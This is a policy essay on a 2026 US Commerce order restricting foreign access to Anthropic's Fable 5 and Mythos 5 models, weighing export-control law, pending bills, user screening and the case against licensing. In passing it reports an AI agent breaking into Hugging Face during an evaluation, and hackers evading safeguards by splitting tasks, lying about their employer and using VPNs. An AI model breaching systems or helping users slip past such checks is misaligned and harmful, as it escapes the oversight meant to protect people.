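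Accounts differ on how far access to Mythos 5 recovered. Five senators wrote in August that the controls had been fully lifted, while S&P Global wrote in July that the agency had partially reversed the restriction. Anthropic's post includes a July 1 notice that access "is now restored", which could only mean restored to a short list of approved users, since Mythos 5 had never been on general sale. The post's June 30 text says that only a set of US organizations had Mythos 5 back and that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on extending access to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Most likely, no license requirement remained after June 30, but Anthropic was still clearing foreign partners with officials informally.

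BIS could still issue another order after this one ended. Two weeks later, Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the president's June 2 executive order.

### Is remote access an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce temporarily restrict exports of "emerging or foundational" technologies on which national security depends. Under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for an item because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries such as China and Russia. The second provision applies to any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the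 control list, so Commerce could act without ECCN 4E091, which it was not enforcing.

The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns the intelligence agencies of particular countries, and Commerce used it to require a license for a bank in Brazil and a French engineer in California. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce could answer that intelligence services open accounts through front companies in friendly countries, so a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. But the same is true of controls on most goods, and Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to require a license worldwide.

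A more basic difficulty is that both provisions concern exports, reexports and transfers. The letter covered two kinds of transaction, "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and "release of the model" to a foreign national. Ordinary use appears to be neither, since the model stays on its server and the user receives only its answer.

BIS had for years taken the opposite view on users abroad. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that remote use of software is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived. BIS also wrote in January 2025 that its controls on weights placed no new restrictions on APIs.

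For foreigners inside the United States, the order's legal basis depends on whether there is a "release", which has to reveal controlled technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily reveal such technology, and that merely potential access is not a release. A Fable subscriber sees no weights, source code or description of the model's design. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights does see controlled technology, so the order had a much stronger legal basis for those engineers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers the company needs to repair its safeguards.

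Commerce has two plausible arguments for reading "release" more broadly. One is that a foreign laboratory can use distillation to extract part of what the weights contain, so giving it access amounts to a slower way of handing them over. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to compiled object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more. The argument would also apply to almost any online service, since a competitor can learn to imitate one by studying its output.

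The other argument, which Rozenshtein raises, is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a foreign user asks for help building such a tool and the model supplies working instructions, those instructions may be controlled technology, and the user has clearly received them. The 2014 opinion is compatible with this argument, because BIS said there that technology might be exported in some cases even when software is not.

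This would justify a license requirement for dangerous answers, but the order also covered a foreign student's request to translate a poem. To justify the broader restriction, Commerce has to argue that Anthropic's filters cannot reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest, making it necessary to block everything as a precaution. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The letter's wording is also an obstacle, because Lutnick named the two models but did not specify a class of answers or identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop.

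Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to bring model access under the law, but a weaker reason to think the present wording already covers it. Under the existing texts, Commerce can probably control the weights and foreign employees' access to them. It has an arguable claim to control particular dangerous answers, but only a weak claim to control all use by every foreign person.

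Two other arguments are weaker. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exclusion for published software because so many people were using Fable. But selling subscriptions, however many, probably does not count as publishing the model. The government might have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers, and Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

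### The lawsuit and the two bills

On June 23, Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order. Legion was an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, and its platform ran on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that it also signaled it would seek an injunction. Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

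The company dropped the suit in July, after Anthropic had restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the company's lawyers as saying the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on whether remote access is an export. This could easily happen again, because a customer has little time to win a judgment before the government withdraws a short-lived order.

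Congress has considered two relevant bills. House members of both parties introduced one of them, the ENFORCE Act, in 2024. It would have expressly allowed BIS to require licenses for exporting certain AI systems and to regulate Americans' work on such systems with, for example, laboratories linked to the Chinese military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) justified the bill by stating that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over transfers of AI systems. Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs* reports that the bill cleared the committee with overwhelming bipartisan support. It went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

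BIS added model weights to the control list that same month under existing law, so it evidently thought its authority over weights was clear enough. The ENFORCE Act would have removed any doubt about that authority. But the committee described the bill as covering exports and transfers of AI systems, which would have left open whether a subscriber's question and the model's answer count as an export or a transfer.

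The Remote Access Security Act would address that gap by adding remote access to the activities BIS can license, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The secretary of commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

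The sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips. One sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill concerned users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition contains no list of countries. A closed model on a server in Virginia is an item under US jurisdiction, and a foreign subscriber reaches it through a network, so the bill would apparently authorize an order much like the June 2026 one. It would even cover the French engineer in California, since she and the server are in different places. The bill would also require Commerce to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but a private letter to one company might not count as a regulation.

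Opponents of the order treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power in June. Its author, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws do not explicitly cover it. A court might not give the floor debate much weight, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt and only one chamber has passed this one. But the debate shows that the House, five months before the letter, thought the authority needed to be written into law.

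The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a Senate version with sponsors from both parties. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* listed the bill in the Senate Banking Committee in the spring. In late November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described it as passed only by the House. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that negotiators agreed in early December to attach three export bills to the annual defense act. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them and will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

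### Criteria, review and the Pentagon dispute

Even if Commerce's legal authority were clear, the way it used that authority would be open to criticism. The department published no criteria, so nobody outside the government could tell what level of ability, or what failure of safeguards, would bring a letter. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak or a repairable fault from an ability that poses an unacceptable risk, and what notice, chance to reply and right of appeal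 a company has (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

Kessler replied that the order was a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, as Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. Asked whether public rules would follow, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen." But he also told the committee that more regulation does not equal more national security. Just Security had warned in June that an administration unwilling to adopt general safety rules may be left with only private, one-off directives.

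Commerce did not consult other departments in the usual way either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process. Skipping that review is reasonable when a danger is urgent, and is one of the reasons such letters exist. But this doesn't fully answer the House members, who had asked about section 4817. Lutnick had also invoked that section, and they read it as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging and controls it. Urgency is also a weaker justification for an order in its third week than in its first few days. Commerce could have put an expiry date in the letter, or promised a review by the other departments within ten days, without delaying the order.

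Several facts besides the lack of a second letter support the suspicion that Commerce singled Anthropic out. Fortune (2026) reports that contract talks collapsed after the Pentagon refused the guardrails Anthropic sought on military use of its models. On February 27 and March 3 the president and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In September the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record for those measures as "slim". When the export order came, Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had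 no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

None of this proves that the order was a reprisal. Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, and the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which has a large investment in Anthropic and no obvious wish to harm it. If the department had wanted to punish Anthropic, it probably would not have readmitted Mythos users after two weeks and lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later. OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 after talks with the administration, though it had received a request rather than a binding order like Anthropic's.

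Sacks's claim that Anthropic had first refused a request would explain the difference. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied it in its statements of June 12 and June 30. The House members asked Lutnick about this, including how much time passed between the first expression of concern and the order. A dated record of the exchanges before the order would do much to show whether Commerce held the two companies to the same standard. Kessler would not even confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, saying only that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

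### Compared with the compute threshold

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | 10^26 training operations, or more once open models catch up | Commerce's judgment of a particular model |
| What needs a license | Transferring the weights | Any access by a foreign person |
| Developers bound | All | Anthropic |
| When a developer can know | Before training starts | When the letter arrives |
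| What ends control | A better open-weight model, or a new rule | A decision by Commerce |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of what a compute threshold misses. They share an underlying model, so a threshold based on training operations treats them almost alike, even though only one had heavy safeguards. Commerce was able to treat them separately, and did so on June 26. A named-model order can also apply to a small model with a dangerous specialty, or to one whose safeguards fail a month after release. And it can stop API use, which the January 2025 rule did not restrict. If BIS had been enforcing that rule in June, Anthropic could still have sold Fable 5 subscriptions in every country where it did business.

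But the order depends on somebody finding the problem and telling the government. In this case, a company with Amazon's resources examined the model within three days of its release. A model that nobody tests as carefully would escape attention, whereas a threshold applies automatically. An order against one developer also leaves equivalent models on the market. Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, and Commerce cannot recall Kimi K2.7 by sending a letter.

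Licensing a named model is much less predictable than licensing by a threshold. Under the threshold, a developer could tell before training whether the weights would need a license and for which customers, and BIS gave it four months to prepare. Anthropic had government and outside testers examine Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, but this gave it no assurance against an order three days after launch. A customer deciding whether to build a product on the model had even less basis for predicting one.

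Commerce could keep the flexible trigger and regain some predictability by publishing its criteria. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items without a permanent entry, to set out the technical characteristics that cause concern. All developers could then measure their models against the same description, though writing one is hard. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker still needs, and how easily others could find it. On the company's own findings, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, so officials who want to use such a scale will need test results from someone other than the developer.

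## Screening users and reviewing releases

A license requirement for foreigners would restrict a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American extortionist. Anthropic, OpenAI and a growing number of legislators think that developers should instead find out who their customers are, that testers should examine a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and that the resulting limits should be the same for American and foreign users. They differ over who should have the final say if the developer and the testers disagree.

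### What companies and legislators want

Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law letting the government block the release of a model. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Amodei made that case in June in response to President Trump's request for voluntary reviews. On November 30, he published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* lists the outline's main elements, including independent safety testing, government authority to block models deemed unsafe, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with "employee-like access".

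OpenAI accepts testing but objects to what the government did with the results. In late June, as the company limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but added, as quoted by CNA, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." That same week, Commerce was picking customers for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter of June 26 named the organizations that could have the model back, and Axios reports that the secretary reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A test can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show which bank or security company should get a powerful tool before its competitors, and a list of approved customers decides that too.

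Legislators who want a regulator to review model releases start from the companies' incentives. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in October that voluntary limits are hard to sustain because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him as seeing "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem". In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups similarly asked Senate leaders to have the government, not the companies, set safety standards and to require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

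### How developers screen users

The crudest way to screen users is by location. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. A developer can compare a new customer's internet address, phone number and payment card with its list, and refuse the account if they don't match. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. Anyone with a payment card from a supported country and a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, can get past these checks.

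A check on location also misses foreign subsidiaries. Until September 2025, the Shanghai laboratory described earlier could have used Anthropic's models through its Singapore subsidiary without breaking the regional ban, because Singapore was a supported country. That month Anthropic extended the ban to companies controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in a place such as China. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help build competing ones.

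The January 2025 export rule would also have covered this subsidiary, based on its ultimate parent, but only if it sought a copy of the weights. The ban in Anthropic's terms of service is stricter because it also covers asking the model ordinary questions.

A developer can't predict much about what a customer will do from the customer's location or ownership. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organizations to verify themselves with a person's government ID before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. This check makes it harder for banned users to return under new names, and it lets the developer give known customers more access than strangers. It doesn't reveal a customer's intentions, so a criminal with a valid passport and no record can still pass.

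By this position's own logic, nationality is a poor guide to danger, but the June order pushed Anthropic toward checking it. According to Mondaq, the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply.

A developer can limit access to its most capable models to customers it has chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them with a similar, widely available model. GPT-5.6 also went to vetted partners first, but in that case the government had asked for the delay in general release.

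The value of the head start depends on which organizations are on the list. A few dozen organizations can repair software that billions of people use, but a regional hospital or a water company has to wait for their patches and then install them. Either a company with commercial partners among the candidates or a government with its own favorites has to choose who gets on the list.

Once a model is generally available, the developer has to screen requests as well as users. If a classifier flags a request as dangerous, the system can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, whose answer is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards of this kind.

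Passing flagged requests to a weaker model makes sense because classifiers raise so many false alarms. Suppose users send ten million requests a day, of which a thousand are malicious. Suppose also that the classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in a hundred is malicious. A developer that closed every flagged account would mostly be banning harmless programmers. With the weaker model as a fallback, most of those programmers get a slightly worse answer instead.

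This affects security researchers most, because their legitimate requests look the same as an attacker's. In February 2026, OpenAI responded with a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people who do defensive security work verify their identity and then face fewer restrictions. The identity check and the classifier compensate for each other's weaknesses.

Developers also monitor accounts over longer periods, because an attacker can divide a job into small requests that each look innocent. They search for patterns across a customer's whole history and across accounts that share a payment method or device. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had caught a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding tool to target about thirty organizations. The hackers had split up their tasks and claimed to work for a legitimate security company. Anthropic spent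 ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it identified them. By then the group, which the regional ban should have kept out, had already broken into a few of its targets.

### The June 2 order and the August framework

Developers run all of these checks. The government's role so far is to review models before release, under an executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce letter. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. In a staged release, officials would therefore see the model first, vetted customers second and the public last. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

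The order calls for a classified set of benchmark tests to decide which models are covered. According to Lau and colleagues, the officials responsible for the tests are the treasury secretary, the secretary of defense acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the secretary of homeland security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, which wrote the June letter to Anthropic, is not one of the three leads.

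The White House finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. The June order, which is public, sets the 30-day period, makes the reviews voluntary and names the responsible agencies. Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who described it to reporters. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, which draws on reporting by Axios, the framework provides for evaluating cyber capabilities and applies only to closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. Nobody has said publicly what "state-of-the-art" means. None of these accounts mentions a compute threshold, and since the order relies on benchmarks, a model's capabilities are more likely to trigger a review than the amount of compute used to train it.

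The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds. Tech Brew suggests that officials may have seen little point in reviewing a model whose safeguards any user can remove. That is a reason to skip testing the safeguards, but not the model's abilities. A review before release is also more valuable for open weights than for closed ones, because nobody can recall open weights afterward. The other likely motive is to encourage American companies to publish open models that compete with Chinese ones. Officials could reasonably hold that commercial and strategic aim, but it is unrelated to the risks a review is meant to find.

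Secrecy also undermines much of the purpose of a review process. A developer can't check its own model in advance if the benchmarks are classified and the framework is unpublished, and a customer in Europe can't tell whether a product has passed. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the five Democratic senators, in their August letter, called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that a rigorous process needs a statute.

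The arrangement also may not be fully voluntary. Mondaq reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model before launch and worked with officials on the risks. Anthropic still received the export order. Since Kessler's warning in July, developers know that declining a review may lead to restrictions, but they have no promise that accepting one will prevent them.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A White House task force, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

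### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace these arrangements with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
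| Sponsors | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) co-led the July version | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations (July version) | "Advanced" models | "Frontier" models |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
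| Power over a release | Suspension in an emergency | Approval needed before every release | Commerce can block a model that looks unacceptably dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest trigger, which is the old compute threshold. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarizes the July version, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification. Heavier duties depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI over the previous 36 months. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes one supporter who defends the spending test as a way to spare smaller companies needless red tape. The summary of the definition does not mention teacher-model training, so the distilled student in the earlier example,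 at 2 × 10^25 operations, would apparently fall outside the Act, although the January 2025 export rule would have covered it.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on audits for most models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce would license the organizations that assess developers, and that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act would not set binding federal safety standards. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), Trahan's November 19 revision lets states keep more protective laws, which the July version would have displaced, but the new bill text had not appeared a week later.

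The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The requirement is the closest domestic equivalent of an export license, but it would also apply to American customers.

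The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Representative Jacobs described the emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

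The bills resemble one another in their reach abroad more than they resemble export controls. A refusal or suspension would apply to the model itself, so it would deny access to a bank in Chicago as well as one in São Paulo, and nobody would have to check users' nationalities. The July version of FRONTIER also covers foreign developers, since it applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained such a model. A French company with customers in New York would have to comply, but a Chinese laboratory that posts its weights online and has no American assets could probably ignore an order from Washington.

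Unless the final text limits export authority, BIS could still require a license for a model's foreign users after the new regulator has approved the model.

A testing requirement also depends on having enough people to do the testing. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the testing requirement in OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. The institute adds that the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. Congress could handle a staff shortage in opposite ways. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require NSA review within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, but would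 let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under a strict approval rule like MONITOR's, a backlog would presumably delay every release, even harmless ones.

### How hard should it be to block a model?

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico obtained in October. The bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with Commerce would report such a risk within 72 hours, and Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did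 not depend on their findings.

The June jailbreak would probably not have met that test. A judge would have had Anthropic's findings but no written evidence from Commerce, and so little reason to halt Fable 5. People who think the June order was a mistake will see this as the draft working properly. Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), objects that the bill arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today, and thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

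Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Zvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the draft weaker than FRONTIER in key ways but points out that an emergency shutdown power is among the easiest for a president to abuse against a disliked company. That risk is a better defense of the draft than Anthropic's reputation, and after the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about it. Requiring a judge's approval seems a sensible protection. The damage threshold is harder to justify, because officials would have to prove an imminent catastrophe when the evidence is thinnest.

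The draft may not even protect the company from another letter like the one in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model. But Commerce sent the June letter, which formally only required a license. A court would have to decide whether requiring a license counts as halting a model.

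### Evasion, commercial pressure and allies

Voluntary screening may be ineffective. The state-sponsored hackers of 2025 got through a regional ban and lied about their employer, and other banned users can get in through resold accounts. Strict checks also cost developers money. If one developer demands a passport and a rival asks only for a credit card, some customers will go to the rival, which is a small example of Schiff's collective action problem. A government rule that bound both companies would remove this pressure to loosen checks, but it wouldn't make the checks harder to fool.

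The evidence on commercial motives is more mixed than the critics suggest. Amodei has said that cutting off Chinese-linked companies cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, which a company that cared only about sales would not have given up. But those customers included potential competitors who might have trained their own models on Claude's answers, so the cutoff served both safety and Anthropic's own interests. A better test would be a restriction that gave up revenue from customers who were not potential competitors, and holding Mythos back from general sale comes closer to that.

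Screening users also cannot prevent harm from a model that has no users yet. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. Identity checks, regional bans and a review just before release could not have prevented it. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses this risk most directly, because its evaluators would test models before internal use.

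Defenders of the position reply that companies act faster than governments. They are plainly faster than Congress. Anthropic trained and deployed a new classifier within eighteen days of the June order, while Congress has passed none of these bills, all of which will lapse in early January unless it acts before then. But companies are not faster than an is-informed letter at stopping access, since the letter took effect as soon as it arrived. Their advantage over the government is in repairing the fault so that access can resume.

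The claim that screening does not cut off allies is true of a product on general sale. A French engineer and an American one face the same classifier when they use Fable 5, and neither needs a license. The claim is much less true of vetted release, which excludes everyone who is not on the list. Axios reported that the loss of the two models in June had set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Even after the export controls ended, partners abroad waited longer for Mythos 5 than American partners did.

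## The case against licensing AI models

Some critics think AI models should not be subject to export controls at all. Many of them would accept safety rules that apply equally to American and foreign users, but they expect that requiring licenses for foreigners would hurt the United States more than its rivals. They argue that licensing causes American companies to lose sales, allies to stop trusting American suppliers, and security teams abroad to lose tools they need against attackers. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly tests each claim, although eighteen days is a short time to observe any effects.

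### Sales, customers and staff

In January 2025 Nvidia objected that the new export rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted that it would give Chinese companies most of the world's chip market. Commerce gave similar reasons when it dropped the rule in May. These arguments were mainly about chips, which American companies were selling all over the world. They had little force against licensing weights, which developers were not selling. But the June 2026 order covered subscriptions, which are a large part of what developers sell.

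Anthropic's accounts show no obvious damage from the suspension. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives its revenue as $11.56 billion in the second quarter, when the suspension took place, and $16.96 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* puts first-quarter revenue at $4.7 billion, so growth slowed from about 146 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The newsletter leaves the cause open and suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation. The suspension may also have contributed. The totals rule out a collapse in sales, but they could hide a modest loss abroad because they combine American and foreign customers and include older models that stayed available throughout.

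Other estimates of the commercial damage are predictions. The forecasting company FutureSearch's bad-case estimate of Anthropic's valuation 90 days ahead recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the order, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every plausible risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers left.

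Software developers have been switching to Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes their requests to whichever model they choose. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that these models rose from under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The article appeared on July 1, less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the rise must have come before the order. Price is a more likely explanation. Gordon (2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a saving of 93 percent for any customer who finds the Chinese model good enough.

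Competitors tried to profit from the order. The day after it, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run without worrying about borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches as responses to the order. The advertising clearly was, but Z.ai must have built its model before the order, because a competitive model can't be trained in a day.

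Large European customers seem to be adding suppliers more than leaving American ones. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters in June that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to Zawya's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Orange said the restrictions had made it "patently clear" that Europe needs AI it can control. However, Francesca Musiani of the French research agency CNRS says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty. A customer with a working fallback can bargain harder over price and leave faster next time, which hurts American developers, but much less than losing the customer would.

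A control on foreign persons also affects the people who build the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that as many as 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The order did not cover those who are citizens or permanent residents, and Commerce exempted Anthropic's remaining foreign staff after two weeks. Rozenshtein expects that a lasting control without that exemption would make foreign talent very difficult to recruit and so threaten the American lead that the control is supposed to protect.

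### Allies and the off switch

President Emmanuel Macron of France made the diplomatic objection at the G7 summit in Évian on June 17, five days after the order. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut down at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He thought it was good that Washington recognized the dangers of frontier models, but called the order "strictly nationalist". Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) adds that Macron promised more money for France's own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down.

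Even so, the leaders at Évian mostly asked for more access to American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called shared access a mutual interest and Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies keep using the most advanced models. The summit ended without agreement on the scheme, and Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

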